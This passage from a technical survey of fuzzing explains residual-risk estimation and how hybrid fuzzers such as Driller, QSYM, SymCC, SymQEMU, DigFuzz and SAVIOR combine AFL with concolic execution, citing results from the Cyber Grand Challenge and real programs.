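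Böhme also estimates the number of paths left to find as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of paths seen exactly once and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. After 12 hours this gave 447²/(2 × 70), or about 1,430 missing paths, for a total of about 6,370. After 24 hours it gave about 110 missing paths and a total of about 5,200, and Böhme comments that the user should probably stop there. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, so the first estimate of the total was probably too high and the second was certainly too low, though neither was off by more than about a fifth.

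### Coverage feedback changes the odds

The Good-Turing estimate assumes every input comes from the same distribution. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption whenever it adds a seed, because it then starts making inputs it would rarely have made before. This is called adaptive bias.

The parser gives an extreme example. Suppose a coverage-guided fuzzer has tried 4.3 billion inputs and has just found its first one with the right tag. That path is the only singleton, so the estimated chance of another discovery is 1 in 4.3 billion. But the fuzzer can now use that input as a seed. If it overwrites one random byte of the seed with a random value, it changes a tail byte with probability 32/36, and half the time this flips the byte's branch for the first time. The real chance that the next input is a discovery is therefore 4 in 9.

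In a less drastic case, AFL had covered 70.5% of libjpeg-turbo's statements after ten minutes, and Böhme's method predicted that it would reach 71.7% after 15 minutes. It reached 83.3%, a jump that Böhme attributes to AFL's adaptive sampling. Most of his later predictions for the same campaign were within one percentage point of the actual coverage.

*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) develops estimators that account for this bias. One type restarts its count of singletons whenever the fuzzer adds a seed. Another keeps a separate count for each seed and averages the results, giving more weight to seeds the fuzzer is more likely to choose. The separate counts worked best in the paper's experiments, while the restarted count was sometimes still too low.

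Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, address the opposite error. If the species are blocks of code instead of whole paths, one input can belong to many species. In one of their examples, the 100th input enters a part of the program that no earlier input reached, and the number of singletons rises from 4 to 1,021. The Good-Turing estimate is then 1,021/100, or about 10, although a probability can't exceed 1.

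Lee and Böhme solve this by counting the inputs that contain at least one singleton. The example has three, so the estimate is 3/100. They tested this on eight programs, with AFL++'s coverage guidance switched off so that the inputs were independent. After 24 hours on the font library FreeType, they had found 425 singletons, but only 59 inputs contained any. They then ran as many new inputs as they had in those 24 hours, and 58 reached new code.

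Across the eight programs, the new estimator's typical error was a fifth of Good-Turing's. A tester who stopped when the estimate fell below a fixed threshold would waste only about a seventh as much time. The improvement varied a lot and was only about 5% on the image library libpng. With coverage guidance switched back on, the same idea made the error up to ten times smaller than with the older estimators.

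These estimates are hard to check on real software because nobody knows how much of a large program is reachable. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes synthetic programs for which the right answer is known. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, examine a suggestion that adaptive bias is smallest when the number of species seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. They note that nobody had been able to test this rigorously without a known right answer.

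Estimates of risk can also help a team decide when to run more fuzzing. *Raise or Check?* (2026) predicts the days on which a code change is likely to introduce a vulnerability, and simulates extra fuzzing on those days. It uses data from 15 OSS-Fuzz projects, covering 15,210 project-days and 968 vulnerability reports. The best of five strategies needed about 92 fuzzing sessions for each vulnerability it found, and was significantly more efficient than the strategies that ignored the predictions.

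### Whose inputs?

Residual risk applies to the inputs a fuzzer generates, and other people may use quite different ones. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) raises this objection for ordinary users, because how often a fuzzer finds a bug depends on how it generates inputs, not on how people use the software. The paper applies the same estimate to reports from beta testers, whose behaviour is closer to that of later users.

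The estimate also doesn't account for how much damage a bug would do. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026), which studies models of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty, weights each class of failure by its severity. A class with weight w and share q contributes w·(1 − q)^n to the expected risk after n independent tests. If q is 2^−32, a billion tests reduce that contribution by only about a fifth, so a rare but very serious failure can make up most of the total risk.

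Attackers are a harder problem because they look for rare inputs on purpose. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) interprets residual risk as the chance that an attacker finds a vulnerability the tester missed, but only if the attacker has similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. An attacker who uses a solver or reads the code doesn't meet that condition.

Suppose a blackbox fuzzer has run the parser on a billion random inputs, which takes about 12 days, and none had the right tag. They all took the same path, so there are no singletons and the Good-Turing estimate is zero. Lee and Böhme count one singleton in such cases, which gives a risk of 1 in a billion. This is an accurate and slightly cautious estimate for the fuzzer, whose next input has about 1 chance in 4.3 billion of passing the tag check. But an attacker who has read the code can write the tag, add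 32 zero bytes and crash the parser on the first try.

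## How does Driller decide when to call the solver?

Driller calls its constraint solver only when AFL has stopped finding new edges, and then only for edges that AFL hasn't reached. It is a hybrid fuzzer, a coverage-guided fuzzer that takes some of its inputs from a concolic execution engine. AFL generates most of the inputs, and the solver finds inputs that get past the occasional hard branch.

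Others had combined the two methods before Driller. Majumdar and Sen (2007), in *Hybrid Concolic Testing*, alternated random testing with concolic execution. Pak's 2012 master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, on "hybrid fuzz testing", first used symbolic execution to explore the start of a program and find a set of "frontier nodes", then generated random inputs guaranteed to reach them. Stephens and colleagues object that this spreads a fuzzer over different early paths but doesn't help with hard branches deeper in the program. *An Exploratory Survey of Hybrid Testing Techniques Involving Symbolic Execution and Fuzzing* (2017) describes the opposite order as a trivial two-step strategy, in which a tester fuzzes for a short time and then uses symbolic execution on the branches that fuzzing didn't take. Driller repeats those two steps in a loop, and most of its design is meant to limit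 how much symbolic execution it does.

### Compartments

The Driller team came to the problem through the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which automated systems find and fix security holes without human help. Salls (2020), in *Fuzzing and Symbolic Execution to Identify and Patch Bugs*, recalls that the team tried popular fuzzers on the contest's programs and saw them fail on checksums, string comparisons and magic values (fixed numbers that a program expects in its input).

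Stephens and colleagues see such checks as dividing a program into compartments. Inside a compartment, many different inputs do something useful, so a fuzzer can explore it quickly. To enter the next one, the input must contain a value that a fuzzer is very unlikely to guess. The parser from the first section has two compartments, one with just the tag check and one with the 32 tail branches.

Earlier concolic tools also used the solver inside compartments. SAGE would solve for each of the parser's 32 tail branches, whereas Driller leaves them to AFL, which can flip any of them by changing one byte at random.

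### The cycle

1. AFL fuzzes the program as usual. Driller doesn't change AFL's logic, and it needs no source code, because it runs the program in an emulator that records the edges.
2. AFL counts as "stuck" once it has gone through a set number of mutations without finding a new edge. The number is proportional to the length of the input.
3. Driller hands the inputs that AFL has kept to angr, its symbolic execution engine.
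4. angr traces each of these inputs symbolically. At every branch, it checks whether the other side would be an edge that AFL has never taken. If so, it asks the solver for an input that goes there. Either way, it then continues along the original path.
5. The new inputs go into AFL's queue, and AFL starts again.

AFL gets stuck on the parser almost at once, having found only one path. Driller traces that path, finds that no input has passed the tag check, and gets the tag from the solver in one query. AFL then mutates the tail and soon covers both outcomes of all 32 branches. The next time it gets stuck, there are no edges left to solve for. The number of solver queries therefore depends on how many edges AFL has missed, not on the parser's 4.3 billion paths.

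Tracing could still cause a path explosion if the engine treated every input byte as unknown and forked at each branch. Driller prevents this by "preconstraining" the input, which means adding a condition that each byte equals the one AFL used. Each branch then has only one possible outcome, so the engine follows a single path. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), written by the hacking team behind Driller, adds that this also avoids a lot of solving, because every memory address on the path has only one possible value.

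When the engine comes to a branch worth flipping, it temporarily drops the preconstraints but keeps the conditions it has collected along the path. Stephens and colleagues illustrate this with a program that fails only if exactly 25 of its first 100 characters are the letter B and the next four bytes equal a 32-bit constant. Once AFL has found an input with 25 Bs, the path constraint records which characters are Bs. The solver then only has to find the constant and doesn't have to search the 2^100 ways of arranging the Bs.

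After finding a new edge, Driller also symbolically explores the code just beyond it, up to a set number of blocks, and generates an input for each path it finds there. This helps with checks that have several parts, where an input that passed only the first part would leave AFL stuck again immediately.

Some contest programs print a random challenge, such as "Solve the equation: 6329*4291", and stop unless the reply is right. Driller fixes the randomness while AFL runs, so the same reply works every time. If AFL finds a crash, the engine traces the crashing input to find which bytes depend on the random number, so that an attack can compute the right reply each time.

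Driller's rule for calling the solver is cruder than Böhme and Paul's because it doesn't estimate how long the solver will take. Driller also waits until AFL has stopped making progress, so the solver can sit idle for hours while AFL fails at an important branch but keeps finding minor new edges elsewhere. Driller does return to fuzzing after each round of solving, whereas Böhme and Paul's strategy switches only once. Returning makes sense if solving a branch opens up a lot of code that AFL can easily explore.

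### The test on 126 programs

Stephens and colleagues tested Driller on 126 of the 131 programs from the contest's qualifying round, leaving out five that consist of several communicating parts. Each program got four processor cores for AFL and up to 24 hours, the same time the contestants had, and the run ended early if the program crashed. The programs shared another 64 cores for concolic execution, and each trace was limited to an hour and 4 GB of memory.

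The Driller paper compared Driller with AFL alone on the same four cores, and with a symbolic execution engine alone. The engine merged similar paths to slow path explosion and prioritized paths that went deeper into the program.

AFL alone crashed 68 programs and symbolic execution alone crashed 16. Since 13 programs were on both lists, the two methods together crashed 71. Driller crashed all of those and six more, for a total of 77. This is how the 126 programs divide up:

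| What happened | Programs |
|---|---|
| AFL crashed the program without help | 68 |
| AFL never got stuck, but found no crash | 17 |
| AFL got stuck, and the solver produced no new input | 28 |
| AFL got stuck, the solver helped, but there was still no crash | 4 |
| AFL got stuck, the solver helped, and the program crashed | 9 |

The solver therefore affected the number of crashes in nine of the 126 programs. Symbolic execution alone had also crashed three of those nine.

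The result for the 28 programs is disappointing, because Driller was built for these cases. Some traces may have hit the time or memory limit, and some programs may have had no missing edge that the solver could reach from AFL's inputs. The 17 programs in the second row show the drawback of waiting for AFL to get stuck. AFL kept finding new paths in them for 24 hours, so Driller never called the solver.

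The solver made a large difference in the programs where it helped. It produced only 101 inputs for the 13 programs in the last two rows, or about eight each. Of the edges that Driller found in those programs, AFL found 28.4% before it first got stuck, the solver's inputs added 15.1%, and AFL found the remaining 56.5% by mutating those inputs. More than half the code that Driller reached was therefore easy for AFL to explore, but only after the solver had got it past a hard branch.

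The comparison slightly favours Driller, since AFL alone didn't get the extra cores. The extra cores probably had little effect on the programs with 32-bit magic numbers. At 1,000 runs a second per core, four cores that did nothing but guess would have about an 8% chance of finding one such number in a day, and eight cores would have about a 15% chance.

Driller's 77 crashes also equalled the count of the top-scoring team in the qualifying round. Stephens and colleagues caution that this comparison is only indicative, because they could refine their tool after the event and the contestants couldn't. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) reports that their own team crashed only 42 programs in the round itself, using an early version put together in two and a half weeks.

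### A program with two magic numbers

One of the six programs that only Driller crashed, identifier 2b03cf01, tests electrical designs. A client sends a circuit design, and the program builds a model of how the parts connect.

The program first reads a 32-bit number that selects a mode. It accepts only two values, 13,980 to build a model and 809,110 to examine one. AFL got stuck here after finding only 58 blocks of code, nearly all of them initialisation.

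The first call to the solver produced inputs for both modes. AFL used these inputs but soon got stuck at another check of the same kind. The second call got it past that check and into the code that reads the circuit design. This code was a large compartment with few constraints on the input, and AFL found 271 more blocks there.

The third call reached 74 new blocks, which add particular components to the circuit. For example, a circuit breaker must have the model number 15 or 20. AFL had not guessed such numbers, although they look easier to guess than 809,110. It does try adding small integers to its seeds, but that works only if the field already holds a number close to the right one.

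From there AFL could mutate the breakers' details, and it found a combination that the program failed to check for, causing a crash about two and a quarter hours after the start. The crashing input still contains both mode numbers, which the solver supplied in the first call.

Neither method alone crashed this program. AFL never got beyond the first check. The symbolic execution engine could easily have solved for the mode, but its paths multiplied almost immediately in the code that processes the input.

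### What Driller misses

Driller uses AFL's record of edges to choose what to solve for, so it shares AFL's blind spots. Stephens and colleagues give the example of a program that compares a command with three names in turn and crashes if it matches the third. All three comparisons use the same function, which checks one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch.

Suppose AFL has an input that starts with the wrong letter. The path constraint then includes the condition that the first letter is wrong, so no input that meets it can match the whole name. Driller would have to flip the comparison of the first letter, then the second, and so on. But another input may already have matched a letter of the first name, and AFL's map doesn't record which of the three comparisons the function was serving. Driller therefore treats the edge as already covered and doesn't query the solver for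 it. The short exploration beyond each new edge can get around this in some cases, but Stephens and colleagues consider it an imperfect solution.

A small change to the parser would cause a similar problem. If its buffer had 31 bytes instead of 23, it would overflow only if all 32 tail bytes were low, which is true of one in 4.3 billion random tails. A solver could find such a tail instantly, but Driller would never call it to do so, because AFL would already have covered both outcomes of every branch.

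AFL also keeps mutating the bytes the solver chose, because it doesn't track which ones they are. On the parser, changing one random byte damages the tag one time in nine. Changing eight bytes damages it about two times in three, and every run with a damaged tag stops at the first comparison. This only slows AFL down, but a checksum can stop it completely. In another of the paper's examples, the input consists of a command and a hash (a short number computed from the command), and the program rejects the input if they don't match. The solver can produce a matching pair, but nearly every mutation of either part breaks the match. AFL is then useless in every later compartment that depends on the command, and Driller becomes an ordinary symbolic execution engine, with the same path explosion. AFL can still usefully mutate data that the hash doesn't cover.

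Stephens and colleagues suggest passing the solver's conditions on to the fuzzer, so that it generates only inputs that satisfy them.

The test programs also suited symbolic execution unusually well. DARPA had them written for DECREE, an operating system with no files and only seven system calls for an engine to model. Team Shellphish called this simplicity the biggest factor in making the contest possible. According to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, most of the programs were also small compared with a browser or a word processor. Stephens and colleagues argue that they were not toy programs, because their designers had deliberately filled them with obstacles to automated analysis. Those obstacles may also be a reason for caution, since such designers may use magic numbers more often than ordinary programmers do. *Concolic Execution Tailored for Hybrid Fuzzing*, a later dissertation, observes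 that hybrid fuzzers of this generation fell short on real software because their concolic engines were too slow.

### Mayhem and the other contestants

More than 100 teams entered the Cyber Grand Challenge, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas in August 2016. Their systems had to attack each other's programs and patch their own for 95 rounds, with no human help. Almost all contestants used symbolic execution in some form.

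The winner, Mayhem, began as a symbolic execution system. Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues used it to find exploitable bugs in compiled programs in *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*. Brooks (2017) explains in *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* that Mayhem combined the two main engine designs, one that explores many paths side by side and one that follows a single path at a time, to avoid both running out of memory and repeating work.

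*The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) reports that the developers decided during the contest that their search for the best single technique was a mistake. The winning system combined fuzzing and symbolic execution, with a feedback loop between them. It also searched near each crash, on the theory that one bug often has others nearby.

Fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs in the contest and symbolic execution found 33%. Brumley warns against reading much into this split, because the figures count only which tool triggered each bug. Often the symbolic engine had first reached a promising part of the code and passed it to the fuzzer. This way of counting would also credit AFL with Driller's nine extra crashes, although AFL couldn't have found them without the solver.

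The contest can't establish Brumley's conclusion that a cooperating portfolio will always beat any single technique, partly because its scores depended so much on patching. Mayhem won on its earlier lead and its defence, even though it broke down in the middle of the final and stopped finding new exploits. Team Shellphish's entry, Mechanical Phish, which used Driller, exploited 15 of the 82 programs, while the next best system exploited 11. But Mechanical Phish came third, because systems lost points for installing patches and it patched too readily. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues later calculated that it would have scored slightly more if it had done nothing.

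Some contestants didn't wait for the fuzzer to get stuck. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) describes a system that ran a fuzzer and two symbolic execution engines in parallel. They shared a small pool of inputs that together covered as many branches as possible. Each tool took its starting inputs from the pool and added its new ones to it. The developers logged the origin of each crash. A typical one began with recorded network traffic that went through the fuzzer, then a symbolic engine, then the fuzzer again. With this arrangement, developers don't have to define "stuck", but the computationally heavy symbolic engines run even while the fuzzer is doing well.

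ForAllSecure, which makes and sells Mayhem, later tried it on ordinary software. *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* reports that Mayhem found more than ten new bugs in objdump, a tool that displays the contents of compiled programs, in about 60 hours on one workstation. Other people had already fuzzed the same code heavily and were reporting fewer bugs. The company doesn't report what its fuzzer would have found alone in those 60 hours, so it is hard to tell how many of the bugs needed the solver.

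After the final, Mechanical Phish played alongside Shellphish's human members in a hacking contest at the DEF CON security conference, and used whatever they typed into the target programs as seeds. By building on those seeds, it got deep into programs it couldn't have entered alone and found more than half of the combined team's vulnerabilities. The people did much the same job as Driller's solver, since they knew what the programs expected and could get the fuzzer past the checks.

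## How did QSYM and its successors make concolic execution fast enough?

QSYM, published in 2018, made concolic execution faster by emulating much less of the program and by accepting inputs from the solver that might not work. Its successors made it faster still by compiling the code that tracks symbolic expressions into the program. On some programs, solving now takes nearly all the time, so other researchers have focused on choosing which branches to solve.

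A conventional engine tries to collect every condition on a path, because the solver's input is certain to follow that path only if none are missing. Yun and colleagues argued that a hybrid fuzzer doesn't need this certainty. AFL runs every proposed input anyway and discards those that reach nothing new, so at 1,000 runs a second a bad input wastes about a millisecond. SAGE already tolerated inputs that left the intended path, and QSYM goes further by deliberately generating them.

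### Less emulation

QSYM runs the program's machine code directly on the processor, using Pin, an Intel tool that inserts extra code into a program as it runs. This code builds symbolic expressions only for instructions that handle input-dependent data, whereas Driller's engine, angr, emulates a whole block if any value in it is symbolic.

Yun and colleagues give the example of `memset`, a standard function that fills a stretch of memory with one byte. If only the length depends on the input, just two instructions at the end of the first block need to be executed symbolically, a comparison of the length with 64 and the jump that follows. The block's other instructions copy the byte across a wide register. They are complicated to emulate and don't affect which path the program takes.

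QSYM also doesn't use an intermediate language, so its developers had to write the symbolic meaning of each machine instruction by hand. It supports only 64-bit Intel-type processors and can't reason about floating-point arithmetic. These gaps don't explain its speed. Of the 126 Cyber Grand Challenge programs used to test Driller, only 13 executed any instruction that QSYM couldn't handle, and such instructions exceeded 1% of the total in only three. QSYM executed about a fifth as many instructions symbolically as Driller did, even after adjusting for angr's longer translations.

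Driller also saved snapshots, copies of the program's state at a branch, so that it could explore the other side without starting again. This works well for an engine that explores many paths from one starting point, but a fuzzer's inputs tend to take different paths, so a snapshot made for one is rarely useful for the next. Driller still needed snapshots because its emulation was so slow. With snapshots, Driller covered more code on 76 of the 126 programs and less on 17. But snapshots took 27% of its time and emulation took another 70%, which left about 3% for everything else, including the solver. QSYM is fast enough to run the program again from the start instead of using snapshots.

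Running from the start also lets QSYM pass system calls to Linux itself instead of a model of it. QSYM treats the results as fixed values, so it loses some conditions and some of its inputs fail, but it avoids the gaps in angr's models. When Yun and colleagues adapted Driller to read files, it failed on five of the 11 real applications they tried because angr didn't support a system call or handled one wrongly.

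### Solving only part of the path constraint

Like KLEE, QSYM sends the solver only the conditions relevant to the branch it is trying to flip. It leaves the other bytes of the seed unchanged. Driller didn't use this shortcut. For example, one contest program lets users create accounts and send messages. Starting from an input that sends a message, QSYM reached the "delete message" command by changing a small part of the input. Driller's input for the same path also replaced the user names with junk bytes. Driller had spent time solving conditions on the names, which a fuzzer can vary on its own.

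Sometimes even the relevant conditions contradict each other. In the earlier example from the Unix program `file`, the program first checks whether a character `ch` is printable and later whether its code is 127 (`ch == 0x7f` in the source). If the seed has the letter A there, the path constraint for the second check is

ch ≥ 32 ∧ ch < 127 ∧ ch = 127

This has no solution, and an ordinary engine would stop there. QSYM tries "optimistic solving", which drops every condition except the last. The solver returns 127, and QSYM writes that value into the seed. The new input fails the printable check, so it doesn't follow the predicted path. But the program still reaches the second check and takes the branch for ELF files, the standard format for Linux programs. AFL detects a new edge and keeps the input. If the second check had run only after the first succeeded, the input would not have reached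 it, and AFL would probably have discarded the input.

Yun and colleagues chose the last condition because it is usually simple and because an input that meets it at least has the right value for that branch. They also tried keeping one or more of the conditions just before it, but in most cases this took longer and found no more bugs.

QSYM also ignores many of the conditions from repetitive code, such as decompression loops. The solver probably couldn't handle these conditions anyway. QSYM counts how often each block runs and collects new conditions only when the count is a power of two. To avoid losing too many conditions, it counts eight runs as one and keeps separate counts for a block reached through different function calls. A block that runs a million times in a loop then contributes conditions on only 136 of those runs.

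In a test on four open-source programs, with 19 seeds and a limit of five minutes per seed, this pruning cut the total time from 94.2 to 63.6 minutes. It also raised newly found coverage from 11.8% to 13.2%, even though the solver received fewer conditions. Coverage fell when Yun and colleagues turned off either the grouping by eight or the separate counts.

### Results on real programs

The comparison with Driller tested the concolic engines without a fuzzer. Each got five minutes per program and started from a published input that already triggered the program's bug, since such inputs reach deep into the code. QSYM found more new code on 104 of the 126 programs and Driller on 18. When Driller got 30 minutes and QSYM still had five, QSYM found more on 98. Driller did better on programs with many nested branches near the start, where its snapshots helped. The results are weak evidence of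 how well either engine finds bugs, because every starting input already triggered one.

A second test compared QSYM plus two copies of AFL with three copies of AFL on the image library libpng for six hours. The seeds ranged from a dummy file of 256 letter As to a set of 141 valid images, in steps of 20%. With only the dummy file, AFL made little progress past the PNG signature, while the hybrid covered more than 20% of the library. That was 3% more than AFL covered with a fifth of the real images. The hybrid's advantage was largest with few or no good seeds, but it remained with all 141 images. None of those images contained an hIST data block, which is valid only between two other types of block, but QSYM constructed one.

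QSYM also found 13 previously unknown bugs in eight programs that people had already tested with AFL or OSS-Fuzz. It ran for only three hours on one workstation. One bug was in how `file` reads ELF files. None of the seeds was an ELF file, so QSYM had to build one with a section labelled "GNU". It reached a bug in ffmpeg by changing seven bytes of a seed to satisfy a long arithmetic condition.

These results are impressive, but five of the 13 bugs were in one audio library, and other people independently found two of the 13 before they were fixed. Yun and colleagues also acknowledge that a fuzzer could have found the bug in the network tool tcpdump, though QSYM found it three hours sooner.

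### What planted bugs measure

QSYM's largest number comes from LAVA-M, a set of four Linux utilities into which researchers had inserted 2,265 bugs. Yun and colleagues report that QSYM found 1,368 of them in five-hour runs. VUzzer, a fuzzer that analyses the program to guide its mutations, had found 95, according to its own developers' tests. (The counts for the individual programs add up to one less in each case.)

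Because LAVA-M's bugs are planted, researchers know how many there are and can count the ones a tool misses. But a typical LAVA-M bug triggers when a few input bytes equal a fixed value, a condition that solvers handle well. LAVA-M therefore measures how well a tool gets past hard branches, but doesn't show how often real bugs are behind them. About nine tenths of the bugs QSYM found were in one program, `who`, so its total mostly reflects its results on that program.

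The main test of optimistic solving has the same limitation. In all four LAVA-M programs, QSYM found more bugs with optimistic solving than without it, and the difference showed within three minutes. `base64`, for example, looks up each input character in a table. The engine treats the table position as fixed, which restricts the character to its current value and makes later comparisons unsatisfiable. Dropping that restriction lets the solver supply the planted value. But LAVA-M is an ideal case for optimistic solving, because the last condition on the path is often the bug's trigger. Yun and colleagues don't report how many of the 13 real bugs needed optimistic solving.

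LAVA-M soon became too easy to distinguish between the best tools. *SAVIOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) added a step that solves directly for suspected bugs. With that step, Driller, QSYM and SAVIOR all found every listed bug and some unlisted ones.

### Compiling the engine into the program

In 2020, Poeplau and Francillon's *Symbolic execution with SymCC* showed that an engine could keep an intermediate language and still run faster than QSYM. Yun and colleagues had blamed intermediate languages for much of the slowness of older engines, but the slow part was interpreting the language again in every run.

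SymCC is a compiler for C and C++ that adds code next to each calculation to build the matching symbolic expression. When the program runs, the processor executes the calculation and the added code together. DART and EXE had inserted such code into C source files, but SymCC works on LLVM's intermediate language, which has far fewer constructs to support. It can reuse QSYM's code for simplifying conditions and calling the solver, and did so in the tests described here.

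The code that SymCC adds to a program first checks whether any of the values in a calculation depends on the input. Most calculations use no such values, so the check saves a lot of time. One contest program fills some memory with pseudorandom data before it reads any input. This step normally takes 8 milliseconds, but under SymCC it took 27 seconds without the check and 0.14 seconds with it.

On 116 contest programs, SymCC was ten times faster than QSYM on average. Much of the difference came from QSYM's start-up, which takes about nine seconds. Excluding start-up, SymCC was 2.7 times faster. SymCC's inputs covered more code than QSYM's on 47 programs and less on 40, which is about what one would expect, since the two engines share their solving code.

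Poeplau and Francillon then paired each engine with AFL on three real programs, for 24 hours and 30 repetitions. These are the average times per analysed input, in seconds:

| Program | QSYM, running the program | QSYM, solving | SymCC, running the program | SymCC, solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenJPEG (images) | 14.9 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 26.4 |
| libarchive (archives) | 19.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| tcpdump (network traffic) | 27.1 | 8.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

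The engines didn't analyse the same inputs, so their solving times aren't directly comparable. Still, SymCC was about 59 times faster than QSYM on tcpdump and barely faster on OpenJPEG, where it spent 93% of its time solving. This partly settles the dispute over whether emulation or solving is the bottleneck. Emulation was the main bottleneck for QSYM on two of the three programs, but once emulation takes little time, the bottleneck depends on the program.

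SymCC led to significantly higher coverage on all three programs, and the gains were larger where it was faster. It also found two serious vulnerabilities in OpenJPEG that OSS-Fuzz had missed, while QSYM found no new vulnerabilities in the same experiments.

In the table, QSYM takes 20 to 35 seconds per input. A fast fuzzer can run tens of thousands of inputs in that time, although one QSYM analysis can produce many new inputs. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, describes QSYM as competitive with pure fuzzing on many targets, which is too generous if it refers to speed.

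### Programs without source code

SymCC needs a program's source code. *SymQEMU* (Poeplau and Francillon, 2021) applies the same idea to compiled programs, using the emulator QEMU. QEMU translates machine code into an intermediate language, then compiles the result for the processor it runs on. Between these steps, SymQEMU inserts code that tracks symbolic values. QEMU already handles many processors, so supporting a new one in SymQEMU takes little work. Adding 64-bit ARM took 17 lines of code.

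On a fixed set of 1,000 inputs for each of three programs, SymQEMU spent 58% less time than QSYM running the programs. In 24-hour runs alongside AFL, it reached 19% higher coverage on average. The form of the conditions also affected solving time. On the fixed libarchive inputs, QSYM spent 7.6 hours in the solver and SymCC only 0.1 hours, although both followed the same paths and used the same solving code. SymCC's conditions were shorter and less nested because they came from a higher-level version of the program.

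SymQEMU was also tested on FuzzBench, Google's service for comparing fuzzers, with 15 trials of 24 hours on each of 21 programs. Combined with AFL, it covered more code than AFL alone on 14 programs and less on seven. Most of the programs came with good seeds, so there was less for a solver to add. SymQEMU also got a fixed share of the processor time whether or not it was helping.

*SymFusion* (Coppa, Yin and Demetrescu, 2022) combines the two designs. SymCC loses track of input data that passes through a library it didn't compile, while SymQEMU can follow the data but runs more slowly. SymFusion compiles the main program as SymCC does and handles the remaining libraries as SymQEMU does. On ten programs, SymFusion took 1.3 times as long as SymCC to run a full analysis, while SymQEMU took 3.0 times as long as SymCC.

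A better concolic engine adds less to a hybrid fuzzer than its results when run alone suggest. When each engine ran alone for 12 hours, SymFusion covered 992 more branches than SymCC on average, or about 18%. When each ran alongside AFL++, the advantage fell to 274 branches, or about 3%. Coppa and colleagues found that AFL++ had reached many of the behaviours that only SymFusion had reached when the engines ran alone. They had chosen programs that AFL++ already handles well, so the gain might be larger on other programs.

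SymQEMU also did much worse against SymCC here than in tests by its developers, Poeplau and Francillon, even on libarchive and tcpdump, which both teams used. The developers had started fuzzing those two programs without seeds and paired the engines with AFL instead of AFL++, so the ranking may depend on the set-up.

*ATLANTIS* (2025) addresses the same problem with external libraries by using a language model to write descriptions of their functions in advance. Its hybrid fuzzer also separates the code that runs the program from the code that solves conditions, so one solver can serve several programming languages. On SymCC's project page, its maintainers called the project "currently understaffed" and said they hoped to get back to active development.

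### Which inputs should the solver get?

A fuzzer keeps far more inputs than a concolic engine can analyse, so the order in which the engine analyses them matters. In *Send Hardest Problems My Way*, Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2019) observed Driller on 118 contest programs for 12 hours. Its engine took 1,654 seconds on average to analyse one input, but more than 85% of the periods in which AFL was stuck lasted less than 100 seconds, so AFL was usually no longer stuck by the time the engine finished. The engine analysed only 1,709 of the 23,915 inputs AFL had kept, and AFL imported just 51 new inputs from the engine.

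In principle, a hybrid fuzzer could estimate how long fuzzing and solving would each take to reach a path, and choose the faster one. Zhao and colleagues tested such a system, called MDPC, and found that making the estimates took too long. Throughput fell from 417 runs a second to 2.6, and MDPC found vulnerabilities in 29 programs, compared with 67 for fuzzing alone.

Their own tool, DigFuzz, makes a rough estimate from counts that the fuzzer has already collected. Suppose a check has two outcomes, which the fuzzer's runs have taken a and b times. The estimated probability of the first outcome is

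a / (a + b) if a > 0, and 3 / b if a = 0

The second formula is the "rule of three", the same bound that applied earlier to a fuzzer that had found no crashes. After a million random inputs have failed our parser's tag check, DigFuzz would estimate the chance of passing it at 3 in a million. The real chance is 1 in 4.3 billion, but the estimate only has to show that this branch is much harder than the tail branches. DigFuzz multiplies the probabilities along each path and gives the solver the least likely paths first.

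DigFuzz used the same fuzzer and symbolic engine as Driller, so the main difference was the choice of paths. Concolic execution helped DigFuzz find 12 vulnerabilities and Driller find five, and its contribution to code coverage was 18.9% in DigFuzz, compared with 3.8% in Driller. *EPfuzzer* applies a rule like DigFuzz's to QSYM, which tries to flip every branch on a path and so produces many inputs that the fuzzer discards.

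A hard branch may still lead to code with no bugs in it. SAVIOR therefore favours branches that lead to suspicious operations. Before testing, a compiler tool labels every operation that might, for example, overflow an integer. For each seed, SAVIOR looks at the n branches along its path that no input has taken yet, and calculates

(1/n) · (L₁·e^(−0.05·S₁) + … + Lₙ·e^(−0.05·Sₙ))

where L is the number of labels reachable through a branch and S is the number of times SAVIOR has already tried to solve it. Suppose a seed passes two such branches. One leads to 200 labels and is untried, so it counts for 200. The other leads to 300 labels, but after 40 attempts it counts for only 41. The seed's score is about 120.

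SAVIOR also uses the solver to check whether each labelled operation on the path could go wrong. In one example, objdump reads a size from a file, adds one and reserves that much memory. If the size is the largest 32-bit number, the sum wraps around to zero. A fuzzer easily reaches this line but is unlikely to generate that value. Driller and QSYM don't solve for it because they solve for inputs that flip branches, and no branch depends on it. SAVIOR solves directly for an input that causes the overflow, much as KLEE checks for division by zero.

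Chen and colleagues report that SAVIOR found vulnerabilities 43.4% faster than Driller and 44.3% faster than QSYM on average. In 24 hours on 11 heavily fuzzed programs, it triggered 481 violations. Of these, 243 were real bugs, so its lead of 88 violations over Driller and 76 over QSYM overstates the difference in real bugs.

Researchers are still working on how to choose paths. *Empc* (2025), for example, prioritises paths for symbolic execution, and *ColorGo* (2025) directs concolic execution. But better choices can't help once the engine has exhausted the available seeds. *Cottontail* (2025) points out that a concolic engine usually produces inputs of the same length as its seed, because it fixes the number of unknown bytes at the start. The engine eventually stops finding new code, and the best practice then is to get fresh seeds from elsewhere.

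## Can a fuzzer pass hard branches without a solver?

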